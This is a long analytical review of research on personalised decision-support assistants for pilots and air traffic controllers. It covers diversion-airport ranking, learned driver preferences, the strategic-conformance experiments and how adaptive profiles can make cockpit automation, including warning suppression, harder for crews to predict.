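The German Aerospace Center has spent several years on software that helps pilots choose a diversion airport, and its first attempt didn't learn from pilots' choices. Djartov (2025), in *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications*, describes how he and his co-authors generated 2,600 imaginary diversions of an Airbus A320 in Germany. An optimisation program looked for weights that kept risk and cost low. Risk rose with stronger crosswinds and smaller runway and fuel margins, and it jumped if the aircraft would arrive with less than 1,600 kilograms of fuel.

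Most of the solutions lay at the extremes of risk or cost. Djartov suspects that a simple weighted sum, like the one in the example above, couldn't fully capture the trade-offs. In a weighted sum, an excellent hospital can make up for a dangerously short runway unless a separate rule forbids it.

The next attempt, *Wings of Wisdom* by Djartov, Papenfuß and Wies, used pilots' own decisions, collected in an online survey of 46 people in autumn 2022. The survey required a current A320 rating. In each of twelve scenarios, participants ranked three airports using seven facts, such as crosswind, remaining fuel and the length of runway left over after stopping. The survey replaced the airports' names with two-letter codes so that participants wouldn't favour places they knew. This also removed familiarity, a personal factor that could matter in a real diversion.

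Spare runway length correlated most strongly with the rankings, averaging 0.94, followed by runway surface condition at 0.72 and remaining fuel at 0.62. These are group averages from deliberately difficult scenarios, so they can't serve as an individual pilot's weights. Most participants favoured the same airport in some scenarios, but in at least two the top two airports were nearly tied.

Twelve scenarios were too few to train a model. Djartov and colleagues therefore shuffled the 36 airports into 988 new groups of three and labelled the best airport in each by its similarity to the original scenarios. They trained a learning classifier system, a collection of rules that the software improves by mutation and selection. It picked the labelled airport in just under 60% of cases, compared with the third expected from random guessing.

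*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* (Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov, 2026) did much better with the same survey. The study used all 7,140 possible groups of three airports out of 36 and labelled them differently. Its best rule-based model reached 86.3% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a neural network whose last layer used the logistic formula extended to three options. A version with simpler rules, which a pilot could read as plain thresholds, reached 78.3%.

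The 86.3% mainly measures how well the model reproduces the formula that generated the labels, not the share of pilots' decisions it can predict. Pilots had judged only the original twelve scenarios, and the formula extended their survey answers to new combinations. Testing whether the model predicts pilots' decisions would require giving it new scenarios and comparing its answers with those of pilots who hadn't taken part before.

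Neither study models individual pilots, since both pool the participants' answers. If half the participants put fuel first and half put the runway first, a pooled model would learn a compromise that suits neither group. Researchers could fit a separate model to each participant, but a pilot who ranked all twelve scenarios supplied only 36 pairwise comparisons of airports. That is very little data for seven criteria, especially because the three comparisons within each ranking depend on one another.

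A cautious design could start every pilot with the same weights and adjust them as it gathers evidence of that pilot's preferences. *DLR Project NICo* (González Cabeza, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes a DLR tablet app that already has such a starting point, with equal weights for distance, fuel on arrival, crosswind and the length of runway left after stopping. The app ranks airports by how close they come to an ideal option on all four, and pilots can change the weights. These weights are configured rather than learned, but a record of pilots' changes would be good evidence of what they prefer.

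Fourteen current or former A320 pilots, in seven crews, tried the app in a full-motion simulator. Their flaps jammed shortly after take-off, which increased fuel consumption and landing distance, and several airports had bad weather. The pilots rated the app favourably and reported a low workload. González Cabeza and colleagues also wanted to know whether equal weights matched the pilots' reasoning, but their published results are about usability and workload. The two pilots' tablets weren't synchronised, so a captain and first officer with different weights could have seen different rankings of the same airports.

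DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025) concluded from these trials that pilots trust the system when it takes their criteria into account. But the crews had no version that ignored their criteria to compare it with, so the trials couldn't show that this was why they trusted it.

More recent work at DLR adapts to the emergency more than to the pilot. Djartov's final method turns experts' knowledge into scoring rules, which include some limits that an airport must meet and others that it may break for a penalty. The rules label artificial scenarios, and a model learns from these scenarios how to rank airports. Hawkeye, a diversion assistant that DLR presented in 2026, changes the weights of its criteria according to the situation.

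### Inferring aims from how someone drives

Diversions are rare, but people reveal something about their preferences whenever they steer a vehicle. Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it.

Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Real-time Learning of Driving Gap Preference for Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, applied the method to cars. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set gap from the one in front, but drivers differ in how much room they like. Five drivers first followed another car manually in a simulator. The software treated each person's driving as close to their own ideal, and described each moment by the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. It then searched for weights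 that gave the recorded driving a high reward, and used the result to build a table of the gap each driver preferred at each speed.

The system kept learning while the cruise control was engaged. It lengthened the gap in the table when the driver braked and shortened it when the driver accelerated. A filter ignored brief touches of the pedals. As with the sensor warnings, the designers set fixed limits on what the system could learn, which kept the gap within a safe range whatever the driver did.

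With an ordinary fixed gap, the drivers had a foot on a pedal 20.3% of the time on average. The table learned from their manual driving cut this to 14.5%. When the system instead started with a fixed gap and adjusted it whenever the driver intervened, the figure fell to 8.2%, and with both methods together it was 7.5%. Most of the benefit therefore came from corrections during the drive, which are also far simpler to process than hours of recordings.

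Personalisation made things worse by this measure for one driver, which the average doesn't show. In a traffic scenario new to the system, driver 2 intervened for 6.7% of the time with the fixed gap and 11.2% with the full system, although slightly less often with the latter. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning from recordings may fail when the traffic or the driver's mood changes.

Different rewards can also explain the same behaviour. If every state earned the same reward, for example, any way of driving would be equally good. The software therefore has to make assumptions about what people care about, and Zhao and colleagues assumed that only speed and distance mattered. Under that assumption, a driver who hung back because of glare from a wet road would seem to prefer long gaps.

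An aircraft assistant could use the same approach to learn, for example, how early a pilot likes to slow down before landing. But recordings from airliners would be harder to interpret than those from cars, because the autopilot does much of the flying and standard operating procedures prescribe much of what pilots do by hand. The software might therefore record the airline's procedures as the captain's preferences.

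### A copilot trained with one pilot and tested with another

In an older experiment, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tested how much it matters whose behaviour the software has learned from. They trained a software copilot to help land a spacecraft in the video game Lunar Lander. The copilot couldn't see the landing site, so it had to work out the location from the pilot's commands. It learned what those commands meant from rewards for good landings and penalties for crashes.

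At each moment, the copilot estimated the value of every possible action, discarded those too far below the best, and took the remaining action closest to the pilot's command. A tolerance setting controlled the cutoff. At 0, the copilot always took the action it rated best, and at 1, it always obeyed the pilot. At 0.6, it accepted any action worth at least 40% of the best, counting the worst action as zero.

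Reddy and colleagues programmed three imperfect pilots. "Sensor" steered towards the landing site but never used the main engine to slow the descent. "Laggy" and "Noisy" both had a working landing strategy, but Laggy kept repeating its last action and Noisy sometimes pressed the wrong button. They trained one copilot with each pilot and another with no pilot, then tested different pairings of pilots and copilots. The table gives the share of 100 attempts that ended in a successful landing.

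| Copilot trained with | Flying with Sensor | Flying with Laggy | Flying with Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Sensor | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy | 10% | 38% | 21% |

Sensor did much better with the right copilot. The copilot trained with Laggy had learned to work with a pilot who mostly knew what to do, and it was useless to one who only indicated which way to go. The other two pilots gained little or nothing from personal training. Laggy did slightly better with Noisy's copilot than with its own, and nearly as well with a copilot that had trained alone. A pilot who flies in a very unusual way may need a personal copilot, while pilots who merely make different mistakes could perhaps share one.

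Twelve people then played the game, and all landed more often and crashed less with a copilot than without one. Four others landed a small drone while pointing its camera at a chosen object, and also did better with a copilot. In both cases, the copilot had learned the basics alone before adjusting to its user. But Reddy and colleagues didn't swap copilots between people, so it's unclear from the human tests how much of the improvement came from personal adjustment. Some players also found the copilot's behaviour somewhat inconsistent. Airline pilots, whose training removes many of the differences between them, may have less to gain from a personal copilot than these beginners.

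### Where learned preferences go wrong

An assistant that learned only from real diversions would learn slowly because diversions are rare. According to European figures that Djartov cites, about 0.3% of flights divert. A pilot who made 400 flights a year would divert roughly once a year, so after a decade the assistant would have about a dozen choices to estimate five weights from. Simulator sessions and questionnaires could supply more, but a pilot answering questions at home has time to think and faces no risk. Djartov also points to research suggesting that people's answers may show how they believe they should weigh the criteria rather than how they do.

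More examples wouldn't always help, because people contradict themselves. A pilot may prefer airport A to B and B to C, then choose C over A. No set of weights can reproduce all three choices, since A would have to score both higher and lower than C. The logistic model treats the contradiction as chance, and fitting it gives the weights that best match the choices overall. That is reasonable if the pilot was careless, but the pilot may have had a good reason that wasn't among the criteria.

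A pilot's priorities also change with the emergency. Djartov notes that pilots would judge the same airports quite differently after an engine failure than with a sick passenger on board. The assistant could handle this by learning separate weights for each kind of emergency, but with five criteria and four kinds of emergency, it would have to learn twenty weights from the same dozen diversions.

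Sometimes a pilot's choice reflects the circumstances and almost no preference. DLR says that crews short of time or information often divert to nearby or familiar airports, even though better ones may exist. An assistant that learned from these diversions would conclude that the pilots value familiar airports. It would then rank those airports higher, repeating the shortcut it was meant to make unnecessary.

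The same problem arises with alerts on an ordinary day. A captain on the fourth flight of a long shift might dismiss five sensor warnings because each arrives during a radio call, or because the captain is tired. The learning rule records five rejections and lowers the value of warning to -0.67, just as it would for a rested pilot who had considered each warning and found it useless. The result is also the same if the captain was wrong to dismiss the warnings.

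The assistant could store the time of day, the phase of flight and the pilot's workload with each answer, though this would again split a few examples into smaller groups. It could also ask before acting on what it has inferred. After landing, it might report that the captain had dismissed five level 1 GPS warnings and offer to stop showing them. The captain could then explain that the warnings had come at a bad time. Asking would turn the learned preference into a configured setting, but it would also give the pilot back some of the work that learning was supposed to save.

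## Do people work better with an assistant that decides as they would?

Learning a pilot's preferences is only worthwhile if people do better with an assistant that follows their preferences. Researchers have tested this most directly with air traffic controllers, by measuring the effect of strategic conformance, the degree to which an assistant's solution and reasoning match the user's.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, notes that a user can see a system's solution but has to guess the reasoning behind it. A captain and an assistant might pick the same airport, the captain for its weather and the assistant for its long runway, but disagree if the weather changed.

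The research began because controllers had resisted earlier decision aids. URET, a conflict-detection tool, often gave its advice after controllers had already seen the problem. They ended up using it mainly to amend routes and to replace the strips on which they kept flight details. Westin describes a paradox in which people come to trust a tool by using it but may not use it until they trust it. He expects conformance to help most when a tool is first introduced.

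### One conflict, several safe answers

Controllers must keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 nautical miles apart in cruise. Suppose two aircraft are flying at the same speed towards the same point, on paths that cross at a right angle. If each is d miles from that point and one turns by an angle θ, simple geometry gives the closest distance between them:

Closest distance = √2 × d × sin(θ/2)

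A 15-degree turn made 40 miles from the crossing point leaves 7.4 miles between the two aircraft. The distance is the same whichever aircraft turns, and whether it turns left or right.

The controller therefore has to choose on other grounds. International right-of-way rules say that the aircraft with the other on its right should give way. Many controllers prefer to turn one aircraft behind the other, because the conflict then needs little further monitoring. Others turn both slightly, which shares the delay between them. Controllers can also change an aircraft's speed or altitude. Westin points out that any of these could be mathematically optimal, depending on which factors the algorithm counts and how it weights them.

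Two air traffic controllers can solve the same conflict differently without either being wrong, which makes air traffic control a good place to test strategic conformance. But a personalized assistant is useful there only if controllers differ from one another and each is fairly consistent. One standard assistant would suit everyone if they all solved conflicts the same way, and an assistant would have no style to match if each controller solved the same conflict differently every day.

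### Controllers given their own solutions

Researchers in the European project MUFASA imitated a personal assistant instead of building one. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulated scenarios. They had two and a half years' experience on average, and three were still finishing their training. The researchers used four versions of each scenario, rotated and with new waypoint names so that the controllers wouldn't recognise them.

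The researchers turned the recorded solutions into advice over the next two weeks. In the final week, the same controllers returned to work with what they believed was an automated aid. Half of its suggestions were the controller's own earlier solutions to the same conflicts, and the rest were a colleague's safe but different solutions, such as turning the other aircraft. The controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. In interviews afterwards, they said they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

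Participants accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also answered faster when the solution was their own, in 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9, and said they agreed with it more. Whose solution it was made no significant difference to how difficult they found the scenarios.

Traffic volume affected acceptance almost exactly as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quieter ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have fully evaluated the advice. If so, they accepted some of it simply because they were busy.

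The design also leaves some doubt about whether the controllers were responding to a personal match, because some solutions were more popular than others. In one of the four conflicts, just over half of the recorded solutions turned the same aircraft to the right. For a controller who had done this, the personal advice would have been the popular solution and the colleague's advice a less common one. The controller might have preferred the popular solution even without ever having used it. Separating the two explanations would require comparing personal advice with advice based on what the whole group does.

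### Why controllers rejected themselves

The controllers also rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions (64 of 256, though TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2* gives 61). They may not want an assistant that copies them exactly, but they may also be inconsistent, distrust automation or have trouble understanding the display.

In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested these three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees (*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*). To measure consistency, they had each controller solve the same right-angle conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic.

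How many controllers were consistent depended on how the researchers defined the same solution. Eleven of the 14 were consistent in whether the aircraft they turned passed in front of the other or behind it. But only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. All 14 solved the conflict the same way at least three times out of four under at least one of four definitions.

Westin found a similar pattern when he looked again at the Shannon recordings. The controllers were fairly consistent about which aircraft should pass ahead, but much less consistent about the commands they used to do it. Only two of the 16 controllers used consistent commands in all four conflicts. A replay copies the exact commands, so it may have copied details the controller didn't care about or would have changed the next day.

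The controllers' questionnaire answers didn't always match what they had done. Seven of the 14 Swedish controllers had consistently sent aircraft A behind aircraft B. When they were later asked in a questionnaire how they would solve the conflict, none said they would do this, and four said they would send B behind A. An assistant configured from the questionnaire would have behaved differently from one that had learned from their actions.

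To test for distrust of automation, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advice came from a human and some from a machine. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, leaving too few rejections to compare the two sources. They rated the supposedly human advice as somewhat safer and closer to their own solutions, though the advice was the same. Two controllers admitted accepting advice they disagreed with.

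The display test used the nine trainees. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016) reports no significant effect of conformance in this group. The trainees accepted 14 of the 18 suggestions that matched their own style (77.8%) and 12 of the 18 that didn't (66.7%). They found one display easier to understand than the other, but accepted advice equally often with both.

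Inconsistency is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, though the follow-ups didn't prove it. Westin also suggests that the Shannon controllers may have learned between the two sessions and come to see some of their earlier solutions as poor, in which case rejecting them was good judgement. An assistant that preserved a pilot's old habits could likewise become outdated as the pilot improved.

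### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, added the comparison with group advice that MUFASA had lacked. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, but two had faulty data, leaving 32 for analysis. The 18 Italians averaged 21 years' experience and the 14 Swedes more than 16, far more than the Shannon group.

In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues first had each controller solve six conflicts by hand, six times each. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised software that handled routine traffic and gave advice on two of these conflicts, one with aircraft paths crossing at 68 degrees and the other at 134 degrees.

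The software gave three kinds of advice. Personal advice followed the individual controller's habits, and group advice followed the habits of the controllers as a whole. Optimised advice was based on neither and was designed to keep aircraft apart with as little deviation from their routes as possible. The software presented each kind with three levels of explanation: a line showing the new heading, the line with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or both with a written explanation.

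The team had meant to train a neural network on each controller's solutions. An earlier study had done this with 12 novices, and its personal models predicted their choices better than models trained on the combined data. In MAHALO, however, each controller had supplied only six solutions to each conflict, and the personal networks didn't learn reliably. The researchers instead looked for patterns in each controller's solutions and built the personal models by hand. This was also hard because most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how much room they left.

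There was enough data to train a network for the group advice. The Italian version learned only from the Italian trials, but more than half of the solutions used to train the Swedish version (720 of 1,296) were also Italian.

The optimised advice also differed between the countries, because the researchers had given the software different options. It came earlier in Italy than in Sweden and left less room between the aircraft. The table shows its target separation and which advice the controllers agreed with most.

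| Conflict | Separation in the optimised advice | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | 6.6 miles | Optimised, ahead of personal and group |
| Italy, 134 degrees | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised, ahead of group |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | 10.5 miles | Personal and group, ahead of optimised |

The controllers' corrections followed a similar pattern. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, they changed the separation in the optimised advice by 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.52 for group advice and 1.62 for personal advice. In the Swedish one, they changed personal advice least, by 0.70 miles, compared with 1.45 for group advice and 2.02 for optimised advice, but the pairwise differences in Sweden weren't significant.

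The acceptance figures for the two countries aren't directly comparable because the Swedes could reject advice, while the Italians had to accept or modify it.

The effects on speed and workload were inconsistent. The controllers responded significantly faster to personal advice than to group advice in one of the four cases, the Swedish 68-degree conflict. Workload differed only in the Italian 134-degree conflict, where it rose as the advice became less personal, but the difference between any two kinds of advice was not significant.

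### Does the favourable conclusion hold?

Westin and colleagues conclude that the study "demonstrated that personalization helps" make an advisory system more acceptable and easier to work with. The results for agreement don't support such a general claim. Personal advice got more agreement than optimised advice in one case out of four and less in another. It never got significantly more agreement than both alternatives.

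One defence of the conclusion is that the personal models were poor. In the Italian 68-degree conflict, the controllers rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice was. They may therefore have liked the optimised advice because it resembled their own work, which the "personal" model failed to reproduce. But they gave these ratings just after responding to the advice, so they may equally have decided that the advice they had just approved was what they would have done. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

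The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that controllers respond well to advice that leaves about as much room between aircraft as they would. The researchers split each country's controllers into two halves by how close their usual separation was to that in the optimised advice. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half left the advised separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.57 miles. In the Swedish one, the figures were 1.05 and 3.24 miles.

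There are 84 possible comparisons between the two halves, covering seven measures, four conflicts and three levels of explanation. About four would be expected to be significant by chance alone. Westin and colleagues report eleven significant differences, ten of which favour the closer half. That is more than chance would suggest, but the comparisons overlap, and the researchers divided the groups after noticing a pattern in the data.

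More explanation didn't raise acceptance. If anything, acceptance tended to be lower. Westin and colleagues give a convincing reason, which is that a useful explanation can show controllers where the advice differs from what they would do. A controller who likes to leave ten miles between aircraft might accept a line on the screen without knowing what separation it will produce. With text explaining that the turn is meant to leave 6.6 miles, the controller can see that this is tighter than usual and change it.

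Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, turned the MAHALO results into guidelines and concluded that a personalised system needs to explain itself less. This may be true if the aim is acceptance, since people seldom question advice they already agree with. It is riskier if the aim is safety, because familiar advice can be wrong in an unfamiliar situation, and an explanation might reveal the error.

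### Acceptance and good decisions

These experiments measured whether people accepted advice, how quickly they answered and how they felt about it, but barely measured the quality of the resulting decisions. In MUFASA and its follow-ups, the researchers told the controllers that the advice would always solve the conflict. The MUFASA simulator kept a running score for safe separation and correct routing, but the researchers used it to motivate the controllers and disguise the repeated scenarios, not to compare the two kinds of advice.

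Controllers ran no risk by accepting every solution, and lost at most a little time by replacing a colleague's safe solution with another safe one. Higher acceptance therefore doesn't show that conformance made the traffic safer or the routes shorter. Westin and colleagues acknowledge that strategic conformance doesn't measure the quality of decisions and will sometimes reproduce human errors.

Controllers may have answered one second faster because familiar advice is easier to check, or because it seems not to need checking. To find out which, a study would have to include some wrong advice.

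CORA, an earlier European project, built an aid around controllers' own strategies. Westin lists the arguments its designers had to consider for and against this approach. If the software normally behaves like a good controller, its users can check it quickly and will notice when it malfunctions. But software that copies controllers will make their mistakes, and may offer no advantage over working without it.

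Whether a close match helps people catch errors depends on where the error comes from. If an assistant normally decides as its user would, and a faulty sensor makes it propose something the user would never do, the proposal would stand out. But if the user tends to leave too little fuel in reserve, an assistant that matches this tendency won't warn them. A fair test would include both kinds of error and count how many of them people catch.

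Westin also raises the ethical concern that matching a person's style can increase their trust in a system regardless of how well it performs. An operator could therefore get its staff to accept a mediocre assistant by making it imitate them.

### Tuning one number

Cocchioni and colleagues, researchers on the MAHALO project, warn that an assistant that mimics one controller could make the whole traffic system less efficient. They recommend that the assistant look for the best solution and then adjust it to the user's preferences where feasible and appropriate. If the solution still goes against those preferences, the assistant should be able to explain why its solution is better.

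They suggest separation distance as the preference to adjust. In the right-angle conflict, with both aircraft 40 miles from the crossing point, the formula gives these turns:

| Separation the controller wants | Turn required |
|---|---|
| 5 miles (the minimum) | 10 degrees |
| 6.6 miles | 13 degrees |
| 8 miles | 16 degrees |
| 10.7 miles | 22 degrees |

The software could choose which aircraft to turn and when, using whichever option added the least distance, while the controller's number determined the size of the turn. The controller could not set that number below the legal minimum. This approach needs far less data than a full personal model because the assistant has to estimate only one number. It also lets a controller who asks for more room see how much further the aircraft will fly.

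Cocchioni and colleagues expect controllers' preferences to vary in kind as well as degree, with the choice of aircraft mattering to some and not to others, so one number won't capture them fully. They also say that matching the group's preferences brings no added benefit. That is too sweeping, because the Swedish participants clearly preferred group advice to optimised advice in the 134-degree conflict. Group habits might at least be a sensible starting point for a new user.

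Westin and colleagues had earlier proposed changing the degree of conformance over time. The assistant would begin by deciding much as its user does, then move towards better solutions as the user's trust grew, acting partly as a trainer. None of these experiments tried this. It would help only if the assistant's solutions were better, and checking this again requires a measure of quality.

### From the radar screen to the flight deck

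None of these experiments tested pilots, and the simulations left out much of a controller's work. MUFASA ran at four times normal speed, with no wind and every aircraft at the same altitude. In MAHALO, the controllers didn't have to talk to pilots by radio. A captain planning a diversion has to deal with the aircraft, air traffic control, the cabin crew and the other pilot at once. That workload might make familiar advice more welcome but also leave less time to check it.

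The case for personal advice is weak wherever pilots already agree on what to do. Westin suggests that restricting individual differences may work better on the flight deck. The Cognitive Shadow's results fit this view, since its model of pilots as a group predicted go-around decisions at least as well as its models of individuals. Personalised automation may also hinder teamwork. Westin and colleagues note that a controller who takes over from a colleague has to understand what that colleague was doing and why, and that personalised automation may make this harder. The same concern applies to two pilots sharing a flight deck, who need to understand each other's actions throughout the flight.

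Like controllers, pilots sometimes have several safe options, such as airports to divert to after a failure or routes around a storm. Tuning one margin could work well here too. One captain might ask for 20 miles between the aircraft and a thunderstorm and another for 30, with the operator setting the minimum. The assistant would then look for the shortest route that keeps that distance, without having to copy the captain's previous detours.

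The consistency results should also apply to pilots, at least as a warning. If pilots resemble the controllers, they will be more consistent in what they want to achieve than in how they do it. A captain might always want a long runway and plenty of fuel on arrival, yet pick different airports on different days. An assistant that learned to favour particular airports would miss what the captain consistently wants.

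The timing of advice probably matters too. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend that an assistant make its suggestion before the user has decided. An assistant that suggests a diversion airport after the captain has chosen one is challenging the decision rather than helping to make it. Such challenges can be valuable even if captains rarely accept them, and researchers should judge them by whether they catch mistakes.

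Researchers could adapt the MUFASA method to find out how pilots respond. Captains would fly a set of diversions in a simulator, then repeat them weeks later with the airports renamed and the map rotated. The assistant would recommend each captain's own earlier choice, a colleague's choice or an optimised one. Some of the advice would be wrong, such as a diversion to an airport whose runway had closed. Researchers could then measure the fuel left on landing and the number of errors the captains caught, as well as how often they agreed with the assistant.

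## Why does personalisation make an assistant harder to predict?

Controllers may be more willing to accept advice that resembles their own decisions, but a pilot also needs to know what an assistant will do next. Pilots already find it hard to predict cockpit automation that works the same way for everyone. A personalised assistant gives them more to keep track of, because its behaviour also depends on whose profile is active and what that profile currently contains.

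### Surprises from automation that doesn't adapt

An autopilot has modes, which determine what it controls and how it responds to the pilot's inputs. A pilot makes a mode error by doing something that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes how such errors lead to automation surprises, in which the system does something the crew didn't expect or doesn't do something they expected. Sometimes these surprises happen without anyone making an error, because the system has changed mode automatically.

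Woods and Sarter found that crews rarely discovered the mismatch from their displays. They usually noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off, and by then they might have little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an instruction just beforehand, the pilots didn't fully understand how it worked, and it gave weak feedback about what it was doing and would do next.

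All three were present when a Boeing 777 from Seoul approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013. *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the aircraft was too high and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to bring it down faster. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so it began to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power, to HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control speed. Neither the two pilots at the controls nor the observer in the cockpit noticed.

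The aircraft slowed below its proper approach speed of 137 knots. According to the NTSB's investigation slides, *Operational Factors*, the monitoring pilot called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, when it was too late to climb away. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

Each pilot also had a switch for a flight director, a guide on the display that shows how to steer. With the autopilot off, turning off both flight directors would have returned the autothrottle to a mode that held 137 knots. Asiana pilots' informal practice was to turn both off and then turn the monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight the two switches were never off at the same time, so automatic speed control did not resume. A pilot who looked at only one switch couldn't have predicted what the autothrottle would do.

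The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) found that the pilot flying had misunderstood the automation's logic, which Boeing's documents and Asiana's training had described inadequately. It also attributed the crash to the crew's mismanaged descent, failure to monitor airspeed and late go-around, and listed fatigue among the contributing factors. The automation's logic was at least the same on every flight, so better documents and training could have explained it.

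### Should software change its own behaviour?

In 1994, Charles Billings and David Woods warned that adaptive automation, as it was then developed, was "a potentially serious threat" to the authority pilots need to meet their responsibility for safety (quoted in Prinzel, 2003, *Team-Centered Perspective for Adaptive Automation Design*). They argued that automation designed around what the technology could do had already made pilots less involved in flying and less aware of the situation. Billings later listed predictability among the requirements for any automation that people supervise.

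The engineer William Rouse had argued the opposite in 1988, saying that software should give more help as a task becomes harder. He thought the software would probably have to start the change itself, because a pilot who needs help is too busy to ask for it. In a review of such adaptive automation for the US nuclear regulator, O'Hara and Higgins note that researchers have seen it as a promising way to reduce the problems people have with highly automated systems.

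Adaptable automation, which changes only when the pilot changes it, avoids the threat to authority but has the drawback that Rouse identified. Woods and Sarter observe that when a situation gets worse, everyone in the cockpit has more to monitor, work out and communicate. Any work the software requires from the pilot tends to fall in the same few minutes. In the engine failure described earlier, the captain's cautious setting meant that the first officer had to type in a route, which delayed the checklist.

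In *Automation Surprises*, Trescott (2026) warns instrument pilots that setting an altitude in advance or activating a procedure too early can also surprise them later, even though preparing ahead usually reduces workload.

Rouse's argument is a good reason to adapt to a pilot's workload, which can rise within seconds, but a much weaker reason to let an assistant change a pilot's profile during a flight. If a captain has preferred long runways for years, the assistant can wait until after landing to update its ranking. Much of the dispute over adaptive automation therefore doesn't apply to learned preferences, if designers keep the two kinds of adaptation separate.

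Supporters of personalisation could reply to Billings and Woods that pilots can more easily predict an assistant that behaves as they would. If a captain always passes 20 miles from thunderstorms and the assistant has learned to do the same, the captain can predict what it will do without understanding the software.

This reply is reasonable for routine decisions by a consistent pilot. But the controllers in MUFASA rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions, which suggests that people can't always tell what a copy of themselves should do. The assistant may also have learned the habit without the reason for it. If it learned the 20-mile rule over flat country, it might still apply the rule near mountains, where the captain would pass closer to a storm to stay clear of high ground. The controller experiments didn't test whether people could predict the advice, so they don't settle the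 question.

The reply also leaves out the other pilot, who would have to predict the assistant by asking what the captain would do. First officers already ask this to some extent. *The Cockpit's Next Revolution* (Cadinouche, 2026), an opinion piece by a commercial pilot, explains that standard operating procedures leave some leeway in how to fly, and that the monitoring pilot has to take the captain's preferences into account. However, a first officer who has adjusted to a captain can explain the adjustment when asked and must still speak up about a danger, whereas an assistant does these things only if it is designed to.

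### How the pilot's expectations become outdated

Learned preferences can drift between flights, and the learning rule from the sensor-alert example shows why a pilot may not expect the result. Suppose the assistant gives a certain warning whenever its estimate of how the pilot will receive it is above zero. The estimate starts at 0.5, and the learning rate is 0.2. The pilot dismisses the warning on Monday, which lowers the estimate to 0.2. The warning still appears on Thursday, so the pilot sees no change. The pilot dismisses it again, the estimate falls to -0.04, and the warning doesn't appear on Saturday.

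The assistant's behaviour changed all at once, even though its estimate had moved in small steps. The captain had concluded from Monday's flight that dismissing a warning has no lasting effect. Woods and Sarter heard a complaint about ordinary automation that "unless you stare at it, changes can creep in", but when the change is that a warning no longer appears, the pilot has nothing to stare at.

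The pilot is also learning, and this can interfere with the assistant's learning because each adapts to what the other used to do. Suppose an assistant's routes pass 15 miles from storms and the captain, who wants 20, keeps asking for five miles more. After several flights the assistant adds the five miles by itself, but the captain asks for five more out of habit and gets 25. If the captain then starts asking for less just as the assistant learns to reduce the distance, the route could pass too close to the storm.

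The assistant can learn from choices that its own rankings influenced. If a captain in a hurry picks a familiar airport because it is first on the list, the assistant then ranks similar airports even higher. There seem to be no studies of how often this happens with aircraft assistants.

### Two pilots and one silence

Two pilots with different profiles may share one assistant. The aviation psychologist Earl Wiener observed in the 1980s that, even without personalisation, pilots in automated cockpits found it physically harder to see what the other was doing. Some airlines required the captain or the pilot flying to approve changes to the flight computer before they took effect, but crews seldom followed the rule. Prinzel cites a 1986 estimate that inadequate checking by the second crew member caused 26% of aviation accidents, and warns that adaptive automation could raise that figure dramatically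 if crews don't clearly understand how it works.

Different profiles make checking harder because each pilot may read the same behaviour differently. This matters most when the assistant is silent. Suppose a sensor is faulty in 1% of the cases in which the crew relies on it, and the assistant never gives a false alarm. The standard version warns of 95% of faults. The captain has dismissed many warnings, and the captain's learned profile now warns of only 40%. In 10,000 cases, the two versions would perform as follows:

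| | Standard version | Captain's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 100 |
| Faults with a warning | 95 | 40 |
| Faults without a warning | 5 | 60 |
| All cases without a warning | 9,905 | 9,960 |
| Chance of a fault when there is no warning | 0.05% | 0.60% |

The last row comes from dividing the faults without a warning by all the cases without one. If p is the proportion of cases with a fault and w is the proportion of faults that trigger a warning, the general formula is:

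Chance of a fault given silence = p(1 - w) / (p(1 - w) + 1 - p)

A first officer who knows only the standard version will take the assistant's silence to mean that the chance of a fault is about one in 2,000. With the captain's profile active, the chance is about one in 166, or twelve times as high. The first officer might reasonably skip a cross-check at the lower risk and do one at the higher risk, but the instruments look the same in both cases.

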